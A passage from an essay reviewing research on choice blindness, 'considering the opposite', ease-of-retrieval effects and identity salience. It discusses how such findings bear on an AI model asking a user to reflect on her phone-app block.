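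The same question could also help her. She may have set the block because everyone she knows complains about screens, and when she looks for a reason of her own, she can't find one. She might then reasonably decide that the block was never important to her.

The assistant can't easily tell these cases apart from the conversation alone. If she struggles to give reasons, it shouldn't treat that as proof that she doesn't endorse the block. It could tell her that "I can't explain it, but I want it on" is an acceptable reply. It could also ask how she felt after the last few evenings on her phone. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that focusing on feelings, without trying to explain them, doesn't disrupt attitudes the way analysing reasons does. But in Hirose's experiment, imagining the pleasure of achieving a value made people rate it as more important, so a question about feelings may not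 be neutral either.

Giving her arguments would probably make her view more stable, but the assistant would then be choosing which view to stabilise. Arguments she comes up with herself could also stabilise her view. If she argues for the block tonight, she may be harder to persuade to lift it next month, when her friend is in hospital and lifting it would be sensible.

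## People who defend answers they did not give

When someone explains a choice, an observer usually can't check whether the stated reasons are the ones that led to it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to address this problem. An experimenter showed participants photographs of two women and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a photograph of the other woman behind each card, and the participant was given the face they had rejected.

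Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped the faces in three of them. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 usable swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. People noticed somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but they were no better at spotting swaps between faces that looked less alike. The researchers call the failure to notice a swap *choice blindness*. Of the people who missed every swap, 84% believed they would notice such a trick.

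Raters who didn't know which choices had been swapped found the explanations for swapped choices just as detailed, emotional and confident as those for unswapped ones. Some explanations could only have been about the new face, such as praise for a feature that the woman they had originally chosen didn't have. Others could only have been about the original, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. People can therefore invent a reason without sounding any less sure. The experiment can't show how often they do this when nobody has tricked them.

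### Reversed moral opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick on opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news. Some statements were on a slip of paper that came off when the participant turned the page, exposing statements with the opposite meaning beside the same ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that governments should be allowed to do so.

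The experimenter asked participants to read three answers aloud, two of them reversed, and to explain them. After each explanation, the experimenter summed up by asking "so you do agree that...?" or "so you don't agree that...?" Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, including a few that they only claimed afterwards to have noticed. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued at least once for the opposite of their original view so clearly that all three raters agreed they had. Participants missed fewer reversals when their original rating was extreme, but they still missed 31% when they had answered 1 or 9. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals than anyone else.

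Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that people who miss a reversal never had a real attitude, because that would mean about half of Swedes had no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. A less drastic explanation is that people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, as Zaller and Feldman argue. Someone could then defend either side of the surveillance question with reasons she sincerely holds.

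### Political attitudes a week later

Participants in the park learned about the trick straight away, so nobody could tell whether their opinions would have stayed changed. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week before telling people. In two experiments, 140 and 232 participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political statements from 0 to 100. They then went over four of their answers with an experimenter, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the midpoint. A random half only had to say what each answer was, while the others also had to explain it. Everyone could change any answer by pressing a button.

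Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. Where people had accepted an altered answer, their views had moved towards it:

| Accepted answers | Average shift after a few minutes | Average shift after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Only stated the answer | about 20 points | about 10 points |
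| Also explained it | about 30 points | about 20 points |

After a week, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from where people had first put them. For answers the software had not changed, the figures were 12% and 17%.

People accept an altered answer more readily when they are less sure of their view, so accepted answers aren't a random sample. It is safer to compare all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones. That comparison gives a smaller but still clear shift of 12 or 13 points after a few minutes, and 5 to 7 points after a week.

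The evidence that explaining an answer adds to the shift is weaker than the table suggests. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points in each experiment, which could easily be chance. People who had to explain their answers also corrected slightly more of the alterations (53% against 44% in the first experiment, 56% against 46% in the second). They may have caught the changes to answers they cared about most, leaving weaker views among the altered answers they accepted. How long they talked made no difference to how far their accepted answers shifted. Explaining unaltered answers did not shift them on average, although individual shifts could have cancelled out. This is mildly reassuring about asking people for reasons when nobody has deceived them.

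Strandberg and colleagues don't think their participants were being irrational. People partly work out what they think from what they believe they have said, and here they had two conflicting pieces of evidence. A simple version of this idea treats the new attitude as a weighted average of the original answer and the false one:

$$a_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,a_{\text{original}} + w\,a_{\text{false}}$$

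Suppose someone first answers 75 and then sees a false answer of 25. If she gives both equal weight ($w = 0.5$), she will answer 50. For her, the shifts in the table would mean weights on the false answer of 0.4 and 0.6 after a few minutes, and 0.2 and 0.4 after a week. The false answer therefore displaces part of the original attitude, and some of that part returns within a week.

### Swapped AI responses

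Developers train many AI models on people's choices between pairs of responses. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people doing this task would notice if their choices were swapped. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some of their choices, a new page showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

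Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% interval, 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. Wu also classified each justification by the response it seemed to describe.

| What the justification described | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response on the page | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps", when only the response on the page had one |
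| The response originally chosen | 69 | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do", which only the chosen response did |
| Neither in particular | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

One of the 42 people's justifications was about why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The participant had chosen a response that explained the link with the planet Venus, but the page instead showed one saying that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised that response as "specific and accurate".

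The 69 justifications that described the original choice suggest that an earlier judgement had survived. The chosen response was no longer on the screen, so these participants must have remembered it to give its merits as their reasons. If they had been making up a judgement on the spot, they would have praised the response on the page. Some may not have read the page, which would make it much less surprising that they missed the swap, but their justifications would still have come from what they thought before the swap. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, though, those merits may not be what led them to choose.

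Of the 111 undetected swaps where the justification clearly matched one response, 62% matched the original. The 91% figure therefore shows how rarely people objected and greatly overstates how often they adopted a new view. The exact split is uncertain because AI models classified most of the justifications, and a second review moved 13 out of the group matching the response on the page. Classifying justifications for unswapped choices the same way would show how many such matches to expect by chance.

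Wu also told fifteen AI models, all since overtaken by newer ones, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. Without that reasoning, four of the fifteen accepted it significantly more often, including one whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

### Whether the effect depends on stakes, familiarity or trust

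Little depended on which face or AI response people chose, so they had little reason to check. But the effect also occurs with serious subjects. During a close Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers on the issues dividing the two coalitions, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that making the choices more personally relevant gave no protection. Even in the election study, though, nobody lost anything by accepting an altered survey answer, whereas someone who asks for her apps back will notice if they are still blocked.

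Strong views do seem to help people notice when their answers have been changed. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* reports that it was "almost impossible" to trick people who agreed very strongly with a statement. That is hard to reconcile with the park study, where people failed to correct 31% of extreme answers, but both studies found that strong views helped. A user who firmly wants her block left alone is probably safer from a mistaken summary than one who is wavering.

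Familiarity might also matter. Wu's participants were judging text that was new to them, and their choices matched the original raters' choices on the same pairs only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many of them may have had little preference to begin with. American voters in 2016 knew much more about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, yet the results were similar. In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) secretly made people's ratings of the two candidates more moderate, and 94% of participants accepted the new ratings as their own and explained why they held them. However, a moderate rating is easier to accept than a reversed one, since most people can think of something to say for a middle position.

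People may also defend answers they did not give because they trust the written record. This is usually sensible, since people know they sometimes misread a question or tick the wrong box, and very few have met a survey that rewrites their answers. Wu mentions a 2025 experiment by Marchant and colleagues in which signs that the experimenter was incompetent influenced choice blindness, as we would expect if trust plays a part. This explanation makes the participants look less foolish, but the results are just as relevant to AI assistants, because users may trust an assistant's account of what they said for much the same reason.

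Finally, some people may notice a swap and say nothing. By the end of Wu's study, 40% of participants had shown some awareness of the swaps, and nine of them had not objected to any swap when it happened. The final questions may have given some of these people the idea that answers had been swapped. But Wu also cites Grassi and colleagues (2025), who measured pupil size and reported signs of covert detection. Wu thinks the difference does not matter for training AI models, because people who notice a swap and say nothing produce the same data as people who do not notice.

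If a person goes along with a false answer out of politeness but privately keeps her view, the answer misreports her view and the question hasn't created an endorsement. Politeness could explain many of the missed swaps in studies that stopped at the first answer. But politeness alone doesn't easily explain why people in the 2018 experiments still gave shifted answers a week later, when the questions were mixed with others on a new form.

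### A chatbot's portrait of a person's values

An AI system can also, without trickery, present someone with an account of herself that she never gave. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion called Day over several weeks. Day was instructed to be a curious friend, and its instructions didn't mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages about work, food, games and worries. They also filled in a 57-question survey based on Schwartz's theory of values. An AI model then read each person's chats and answered the same survey on their behalf.

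Participants compared two unlabelled charts, one based on their own answers and one on the AI model's. Five of the 20 preferred the model's. A companion paper, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model's answers were within one point of the participant's on a six-point scale 64% of the time. Two random answers would be that close 44% of the time.

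Some of the five may well have learned something. They didn't know which chart was which, so they weren't just deferring to an AI. One realised that she had misread survey questions that the model had interpreted correctly. Another said that she habitually picked answers near the middle, which she put down to Korean norms about answering surveys. The chats also recorded what people talked about when nobody was asking about their values, which can be better evidence than a survey answer. Participants were also selective about which portraits they accepted. When AI models answered personal questions in the participants' voices, participants rated the version based on their chats 4.8 out of 6 for likeness, and a version designed to have opposite values 2.3.

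However, a chart of 19 values is hard to judge by eye. If ten participants recognised their own answers and the other ten guessed, we would expect five to pick the model's chart. Participants explained their choices afterwards, and the choice-blindness experiments show how easily people can give reasons that may have played no part in a choice. The misread questions are a persuasive explanation because anyone could check them against the survey, but a general feeling that the chart looks right is much weaker evidence.

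The clearest signs of suggestion came after participants learned which chart was which and read the model's reasoning for each answer. According to the companion paper, some found the reasoning so persuasive that they revised their view of themselves on the spot, and several noticed this happening. One participant, who had preferred his own chart, wondered whether the model had picked up "what I really believe versus what I want". He may have been right, but he may also have been reading a fluent argument about himself with no equally fluent argument on the other side. Yun and colleagues say they measured only whether a portrait seems right to the person, not whether it is right.

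Researchers could separate insight from suggestion by giving some participants a portrait of their values with a few deliberate errors, explained as fluently as the rest. If people accepted the errors about as often as the accurate parts, their agreement would show little about their values.

### Agreeing with an assistant's summary

Suppose the user tells her assistant about her app block. She mentions twice that she sleeps badly after scrolling, and once that she has a lot of work. The assistant says, "So what you really value is getting more done." She says, "Yeah, I suppose so." The assistant can now base tonight's decision on a value she has confirmed, although sleep was probably the bigger reason.

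How much her yes is worth depends mainly on how often people agree with summaries that are wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that the summary is right before she answers, $a$ the chance that she agrees with a right one, and $b$ the chance that she agrees with a wrong one:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose the assistant's summaries are right 70% of the time and the user agrees with 95% of the right ones. Her yes would be strong evidence that a summary is right if she rarely agreed with wrong ones. If she accepts half of the wrong ones, as people did with altered political answers, her yes raises the chance that the summary is right from 70% to 82%. If she accepts 91% of them, as in Wu's study, the chance rises only to 71%, so the assistant learns almost nothing by asking her.

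These rates may not carry over to real conversations. The experimenters presented false answers as a record of what people had said, whereas a summary is openly the assistant's interpretation, which should make it easier to reject. But most of the experiments reversed people's views, while an assistant is more likely to get the emphasis slightly wrong, which is harder to spot. The word "really" can also make the summary harder to reject, because it implies that the assistant has found something deeper than what she said.

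What she says after "yes" can be more informative than the yes itself. If she says, "Yes, I've got so much to do," she may only be repeating the summary. If she says, "Yes, I was useless on Tuesday after four hours' sleep," she has returned to her own reason, which doesn't match the summary she just agreed to. The assistant should treat that reply as a correction, much as the 69 justifications in Wu's study pointed back to the original choice.

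The assistant could also ask her to say in her own words what matters most before it offers a summary. If it offers one, "What have I got wrong?" is a better question than "Is that right?" Johansson and colleagues were confident that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them, though they didn't test this.

A mistaken summary can do more harm if the assistant saves it. Next week it might tell the user, "You told me that what matters most to you is getting more done." She agreed to that summary but never said it herself, and she may not remember the difference. She would be in nearly the same position as someone reading an altered survey answer. If she explains why productivity matters so much to her, she may come to believe it. If the assistant saved her own words alongside the summary, she could at least check what she had said.

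## Asking people to consider the opposite

The question "What have I got wrong?" invites the user to look for mistakes in someone else's account of her. Psychologists have long recommended a similar technique for checking one's own first judgements, called *considering the opposite*, in which people think of reasons those judgements might be wrong. Researchers have mostly tested it on judgements about facts, where they can often tell whether people end up closer to the truth.

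### Weighing evidence about the death penalty

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried the technique on two biases in *Considering the opposite*. One was *biased assimilation*, the tendency to find new evidence more convincing when it supports what you already think. In an earlier experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty had both become more extreme after reading evidence against their own side. As Edwards (1996) describes the explanation, people accept arguments they agree with at face value and look for flaws in the others.

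The other bias affects how people test a hunch about someone's personality. For example, someone who suspects that a stranger is outgoing might ask what he enjoys about parties, and almost anyone's answer would sound outgoing.

Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants in total. They prompted some to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. For comparison, they told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

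*How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes the instructions in the death penalty experiment. Some participants were told to weigh the evidence like an impartial judge or juror, and they were just as biased as people in the earlier experiment. Others were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. These participants didn't rate the studies they agreed with as better, and their views didn't become more extreme. In the personality experiment, asking people to consider the opposite also worked better than telling them to be impartial.

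If people are already trying to be fair and lack only a method, an assistant won't achieve much by asking a user to think carefully and honestly about her app block. But the successful instruction asked people to apply the same standard to both sides, whereas most later experiments have asked participants to list reasons against a particular answer.

### Reasons against a number

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this version on anchoring, the pull of a suggested number on later estimates. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers, told each that he thought it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks, and asked what it was worth. Before half of them gave an estimate, he also mentioned that a friend thought his figure was too low (or too high), and asked what argued against it. The other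 half estimated 2,520 marks on average after hearing the lower figure and 3,563 after hearing the higher one, a gap of 1,043 marks. Among the experts asked for counterarguments, the gap was 347 marks.

The experts might simply have felt freer to disagree with a customer once his friend had done so. Mussweiler and colleagues doubt this, because the low estimates rose too, and telling a customer that his car is worth more than he thinks would not offend him. However, the friend's remark was also a second opinion, and the experts may have moved towards it whether or not they found good arguments of their own.

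In *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020) asked 1,221 British public managers and employees to set a deadline for answering citizens' emails and to rate an employee's performance out of 100. Participants first saw a low or a high number, and some then gave two reasons why it was too low or too high before answering.

| Average answer | After a low number | After a high number | Gap |
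|---|---|---|---|
| Email deadline, no reasons | 3.7 days | 23.7 days | 20.0 |
| Email deadline, two reasons | 5.2 days | 19.0 days | 13.8 |
| Performance rating, no reasons | 69.7 | 88.2 | 18.6 |
| Performance rating, two reasons | 71.7 | 81.6 | 9.8 |

Giving reasons reduced the gap by about a third for the deadline and almost half for the rating. But everyone saw a number, and everyone who gave reasons argued against it, so the reasons may have undone the number's influence or added a separate influence in the opposite direction.

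A second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues separated these possibilities. They asked 31 German students whether the chance that Chancellor Kohl would win the next election was above or below 20%, or above or below 80%, and then asked for an estimate. They also asked about the nomination of an opposition leader, Oskar Lafontaine. Some students first listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none. Estimates were about one standard deviation higher after arguments for than after arguments against, and about two thirds of a standard deviation higher after the high number than after the low one. The effect of the number was much the same whichever arguments students listed.

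So asking people for arguments shifted their answers whether or not those arguments were meant to oppose the number they had seen. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that someone who wrongly suspects a bias can make an accurate judgement worse by considering the opposite.

### Ten reasons and two reasons

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that we would have expected it. The standard advice is to think of ways things could have gone differently. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that this can make the bias worse.

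Students read a description of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. In the first experiment, with 56 students, those who didn't know the result gave the side they were asked about a 55% chance of winning on average. Others learned who had won, listed ways the losing side could have won, and then estimated the chance of that outcome. Students asked for two ways said 45%, which was not significantly different from 55%. Those asked for ten said 24%, although they had come up with almost seven ways on average.

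In the second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely the actual result would have seemed to them if they hadn't known it. Students who didn't know the result said 48%. Those who knew it and listed nothing said 58%, showing the ordinary hindsight bias. Students asked to list two alternatives said 54%, and those asked for ten said 68%. The students asked for ten also rated the task much harder, with a median difficulty of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for those asked for two.

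The evidence that listing two alternatives helps is weak. The 54% did not differ significantly from either the 48% for students who didn't know the result or the 58% for students who had listed nothing.

Sanna and colleagues think that students took the difficulty of thinking of ways the Gurkhas could have won as evidence that they couldn't easily have won. People may draw the same kind of conclusion about themselves. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) asked people to recall 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively. Those who recalled 12 rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled 6, even though they had come up with twice as many examples.

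*Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007) reviews several experiments that count against a simpler explanation, that long lists are unconvincing because later reasons are usually worse. People who only read someone else's arguments were more persuaded by a long list than a short one, so the extra arguments weren't bad. When the experimenters in the assertiveness study told people that background music was making recall difficult, those who recalled more examples rated themselves as more assertive. Students who listed five ways the war could have gone differently showed more hindsight bias if they were tensing their brows, which makes thinking feel difficult.

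The review also covers predictions people make about themselves. Four weeks before an exam, students who listed three reasons why they might fail became less confident of success, but those who listed twelve did not. Professional market analysts became less optimistic about a company's plans after thinking of two ways the plans could fail, but not after trying to think of twelve.

### Whether the backfire is real

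Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) tried to repeat the assertiveness result with 661 people and failed. They also ran three studies in which people recalled few or many details or reasons before making judgements as eyewitnesses. In three of their four studies the longer task felt harder, as expected, but it didn't affect how confident or assertive people said they were.

The published record as a whole is disputed. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined many experiments on ease of recall and found a moderate effect ($d$ of roughly 0.4), even after correcting for publication bias. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that the correction was too small. Of the 128 published tests it analyzed, 83% were significant, but the pattern of results suggested that only about 8% of all the tests researchers ran would have been. Its corrected average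 effect was close to zero, which fits another failed attempt, with 1,323 people, to repeat the assertiveness study.

Replication Index adds that Sanna later retracted eight articles, including one on ease of recall, under suspicion of fraud. It doesn't identify the war experiments as among them. But Sanna also worked on the brow and exam experiments, so much of the evidence that considering the opposite can backfire comes from one researcher. The independent study of market analysts found that the long list didn't help, but not that it made things worse.

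Difficulty may still matter in some cases. Some of the better results in the Replication Index analysis come from judgements where people have little other information, such as how well they remember a particular New Year's Eve. Most adults, by contrast, already have a good idea of how assertive they are. Finding a list hard to write might sway a user who has never thought about whether her block should allow exceptions, but it probably won't change the mind of one who decided weeks ago to allow none.

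### Why the technique works on some tasks

A registered report tested considering the opposite again in 2023. A journal reviews and accepts the plan for such a study before anyone knows the results. Participants in the control group preferred to read material they agreed with (selective exposure) and also showed biased assimilation. There was little evidence that considering the opposite reduced selective exposure, and it did not significantly reduce biased assimilation, which it had removed in 1984. Teaching people about bias did no better. A message about social norms reduced selective exposure but not biased assimilation.

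The technique may do better with anchoring partly because the bias is so recent. The mechanics had heard a number less than a minute earlier, and a few facts about the car were enough to weaken its influence. Someone's view of the death penalty may rest on years of argument, loyalty and feeling, and she can imagine a study with the opposite result without giving any of that up.

It is also easier for the instruction to succeed in the anchoring experiments. If people see a high number and then list reasons why it is too high, any influence those reasons have will lower their estimates, which the researchers will count as a reduction in bias. In the death penalty experiment, the instruction didn't favour either side, so it could only work by making people more even-handed. That is a harder test, and even-handedness is closer to what an assistant should want from a reflective question.

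### Balancing reasons or adding a doubt

In the war experiments, the students who didn't know the result provided a benchmark for everyone else. A user deciding whether she stands behind her app block has no such benchmark. If she changes her answer after considering the opposite, the assistant can only assess whether her reasons are better balanced than before, not whether the new answer is more accurate.

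Zaller and Feldman's sampling model shows how the same request can balance one person's reasons and unbalance another's. With six reasons for keeping the block and four against, the user kept it 67% of the time after a neutral question and 83% when the wording reminded her of a reason for keeping it. If the assistant follows that wording by asking for one reason on the other side, she has one of each, and the third reason she thinks of decides. Five of the remaining eight reasons favour the block:

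$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{5}{8} \approx 0.63$$

That is close to the 67% she would have given without any prompting, so the request has roughly cancelled the effect of the wording. But if the first question was neutral and the assistant asks for a reason against the block just to be careful, she keeps it only 42% of the time, so the request has created a bias where there was none.

The reason she gives may also be new to her. If the assistant asks why keeping the block might be a mistake, she could say that adults shouldn't need software to control themselves. Even if she had never believed this, it could bother her for the rest of the evening. The assistant has helped her complete her view if she would have had the thought anyway and taken it seriously. But if it bothers her only because she had to come up with an answer, the assistant has created a doubt that she mistakes for her own.

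### How many reasons to ask for

The number of counter-reasons an assistant requests could also decide the answer. Suppose the user wants to lift the block and rates her support for doing so at 55 out of 100. She will go ahead if it stays above 50. The assistant asks her for $k$ reasons to leave the block on. She can easily think of four, and each lowers her support by 4 points. Each further reason she is asked for and can't find raises it by $d$ points, because she takes the difficulty as a sign that the case for the block is thin:

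$$L(k) = 55 - 4\min(k,4) + d\max(0,\,k-4)$$

The numbers are invented, but they show how the two effects combine. The table compares a $d$ of 5 with a $d$ of zero, which would be the right value if difficulty has no effect, as the critics claim.

| Reasons requested | Support for lifting if difficulty counts ($d=5$) | Support for lifting if it doesn't ($d=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55, lifts it | 55, lifts it |
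| One | 51, lifts it | 51, lifts it |
| Two | 47, leaves it on | 47, leaves it on |
| Four | 39, leaves it on | 39, leaves it on |
| Ten | 69, lifts it | 39, leaves it on |

If the difficulty of finding reasons affects her judgment, asking for ten leaves her surer about lifting the block than she was at the start, even though every reason she found was against it. If difficulty has no effect, the number still matters, because she lifts the block after giving one reason and leaves it on after giving two. Neither request seems unfair, but when a user is this close to undecided, her answer depends on a number the assistant may have picked without much thought.

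Nagtegaal and colleagues chose to ask for two reasons after informally trying three on six people, who mostly found the third harder. That is a sensible way to keep a task easy, but it doesn't show that two is the right number for a question about values. An assistant could leave the number open and ask whether anything counts against lifting the block. People who decide for themselves how many reasons to give usually stop before thinking of more becomes difficult, so this should avoid most of the problem with long lists. The question would still favour one side unless the assistant also asked what counts in favour of lifting the block.

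Telling the user to ignore the difficulty may not work either. Schwarz and colleagues describe an experiment, also by Sanna and Schwarz, in which people predicted the popular vote the day before the 2000 US presidential election and tried to recall their predictions five weeks later. Before recalling them, some people listed twelve ways Al Gore could have won, then read that this task was extremely hard and perhaps only possible for people who knew a lot about politics. They had predicted a 4.7-point Gore lead but recalled predicting 7.5 points. They seem to have given their list too much weight once the difficulty was explained away.

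An assistant will probably ask for counter-reasons mainly when it doubts a request. If it asks users who want to lift a block, but never users who want to set one, more blocks will stay in place, and each user will have supplied the reasons for keeping hers. The assistant should apply the instruction from the death penalty experiment to its own behaviour. Before asking a user for reasons against lifting her block, it could check whether it would have asked for reasons against the block when she set it.

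## How a question selects the identity a person answers from

The woman who set the block is also a friend, an employee and, at eleven at night, a tired person on a sofa. These roles come with different ideas of how to spend an evening. *Identity salience* is how active one of a person's roles or group memberships is in their mind. A question can increase it without giving any reason for or against the block.

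Hazel Markus and Ziva Kunda used the term *working self-concept* for the part of a person's self-knowledge that is active at a given moment. Oyserman (2017), in *An identity based motivation framework for self regulation*, describes what comes to mind as a working subset of what is in memory. People don't usually notice that only part of their self-knowledge is active, because whichever part is active feels like "me". In *Identity-Based Motivation*, Oyserman calls the evidence that the self is stable and guides action "surprisingly sparse".

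A role can affect an answer more than a single reminder does. In Zaller and Feldman's model, a reminder adds one consideration to the few a person is weighing. A role also affects what those considerations mean to her. Answering as a friend, she may see an unread message as a duty and a reason to lift the block, while as an employee she may see it as a distraction and a reason to keep the block.

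### Choices that follow the active identity

LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk (2010), in *The conflicting choices of alternating selves*, brought one of each participant's identities to mind before asking them to choose between options. Some identities were roles, such as student or family member, and others were cultural, such as Chinese or American. People's choices moved towards whichever identity was active, and conflicted with those they would have made with another identity active. They found this only among people who held the identity and identified with it. Asking a user to answer "as a runner" should therefore do little if she doesn't run.

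This makes the effect hard to classify. The values behind each answer are the person's own, as when a question completes an endorsement. But another fair question would have produced a different answer, which is a sign that the endorsement was manufactured.

*Social Identity and Preferences* (Benjamin, Choi and Strickland, 2007) reports two laboratory experiments in which economists used identity cues to study patience and attitudes to risk. Asian-American participants made more patient choices when their ethnicity was salient. Black participants made more risk-averse choices when their race was salient, but only if they were not immigrants. A gender cue moved choices towards what participants believed was more common for their gender, but the version published in 2010 no longer reported this effect. The other results also need repeating, because testing several identities against more than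 one kind of preference will produce some apparent effects by chance.

To interpret experiments like these, researchers assume that a cue changes how much weight an identity gets, but not what that identity recommends. Let $x_i$ be what identity $i$ recommends and $w_i$ its weight, with the weights adding up to one. The person's choice is then:

$$x = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

If people become more patient when their ethnicity gets more weight, that identity must favor more patience than their other identities do on balance. The experiment shows the direction of an identity's effect, but not how much weight the identity should have. The control group's choices don't show the right weight either, because its members also have some identity active, perhaps just that of a student earning a few dollars in a laboratory.

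### Bankers who think about their jobs

*Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) used an identity cue to study cheating. The Chicago Booth Review (2015) reports that the researchers tested 128 employees of a large international bank and 80 from other banks. Some first answered questions about their professional background, while a control group answered questions unrelated to work. Each employee then tossed a coin ten times and could earn up to $200 depending on the results they reported. Those asked about their work were more dishonest than the control group, and the researchers estimated that 26% of them had cheated.

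Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. The effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Prior knowledge of similar research doesn't explain this result. About 30% of the Asia Pacific bankers said they knew of such research, but among the rest, those who had thought about their jobs reported an average of 5.3 winning tosses, compared with 5.2 in the control group.

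The questions about work do seem to have brought banking to mind for the Asia Pacific bankers. When they filled in the missing letters of words, those who had answered these questions formed slightly more banking words, such as "saving" and "credit" (1.7 on average, against 1.4 for the others). The Middle Eastern bankers showed no such difference, though the puzzles may have failed to detect one. Given a word ending in "ock", 47 of the 71 who had answered questions about work wrote "clock" and only two wrote "stock".

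The banks in the two studies were also different. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less willing to let their staff participate. Both results could be right if "banker" stands for different norms at different banks. In that case, an assistant that mentions a user's work can't be sure whether the user will think of, say, getting enough sleep or answering her manager before midnight.

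### Being a voter and voting

A smaller cue is the choice between a noun and a verb. In experiments published in 2011, Christopher Bryan and colleagues gave people a ten-question survey about an upcoming election. They asked some people how important it was to them "to be a voter" and others how important it was to them "to vote". The researchers expected the noun to make voting seem like a way to claim a valued identity.

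Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) summarise the results in *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior*. Among 88 Californians in the 2008 presidential election, turnout was 95.5% with the noun and 81.8% with the verb. Among 214 people in New Jersey's 2009 election for governor, it was 89.9% and 79.0%. These are very large effects for a change of a few words, but if the Californians were split evenly between the two wordings, the gap there was only six people.

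Gerber and colleagues then gave the same questions by phone to 4,468 registered voters in the four days before the 2014 primaries in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee. Turnout was 30.1% with the noun wording and 31.1% with the verb wording, and the data rule out the noun wording raising turnout by more than about 2 points.

The original researchers objected that hardly anyone cares about being "a voter" in a primary, especially an uncontested one. Gerber's group ran another test in more prominent elections in 2015 and again reported no effect. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, reanalysed that data and argued that the published analysis included so many overlapping control variables that a few people had too much influence on the result. Across 270 reasonable ways of analysing the data, they found a median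 gain of 3.6 points, which a permutation test suggested was unlikely to be chance. In a wider set of 1,200 analyses, the median was 2.9 points.

Although Bryan had a stake in the outcome, the method shows clearly how much each choice of analysis matters. But an effect of 3 or 4 points is much smaller than the original 11 to 14, and a later experiment is evidence against even that. Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, preregistered a test with 2,219 registered voters, who took the survey online the day before the 2016 presidential election. The design met the main objections to the earlier tests. Turnout was 75.9% with the noun, 78.5% with the verb, and 77.8% among people who answered questions about shopping instead. Allowing for chance, the noun could have lowered turnout by up to about 7 points or raised it by up to about 1.

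Although the noun didn't raise turnout, it did affect what people said. In the 2014 phone survey, it led to significantly more positive answers about taking part in elections on seven of the ten questions, when chance alone would produce fewer than one such difference. Some people may have understood the two wordings differently, since caring about being a voter isn't quite the same as caring about voting.

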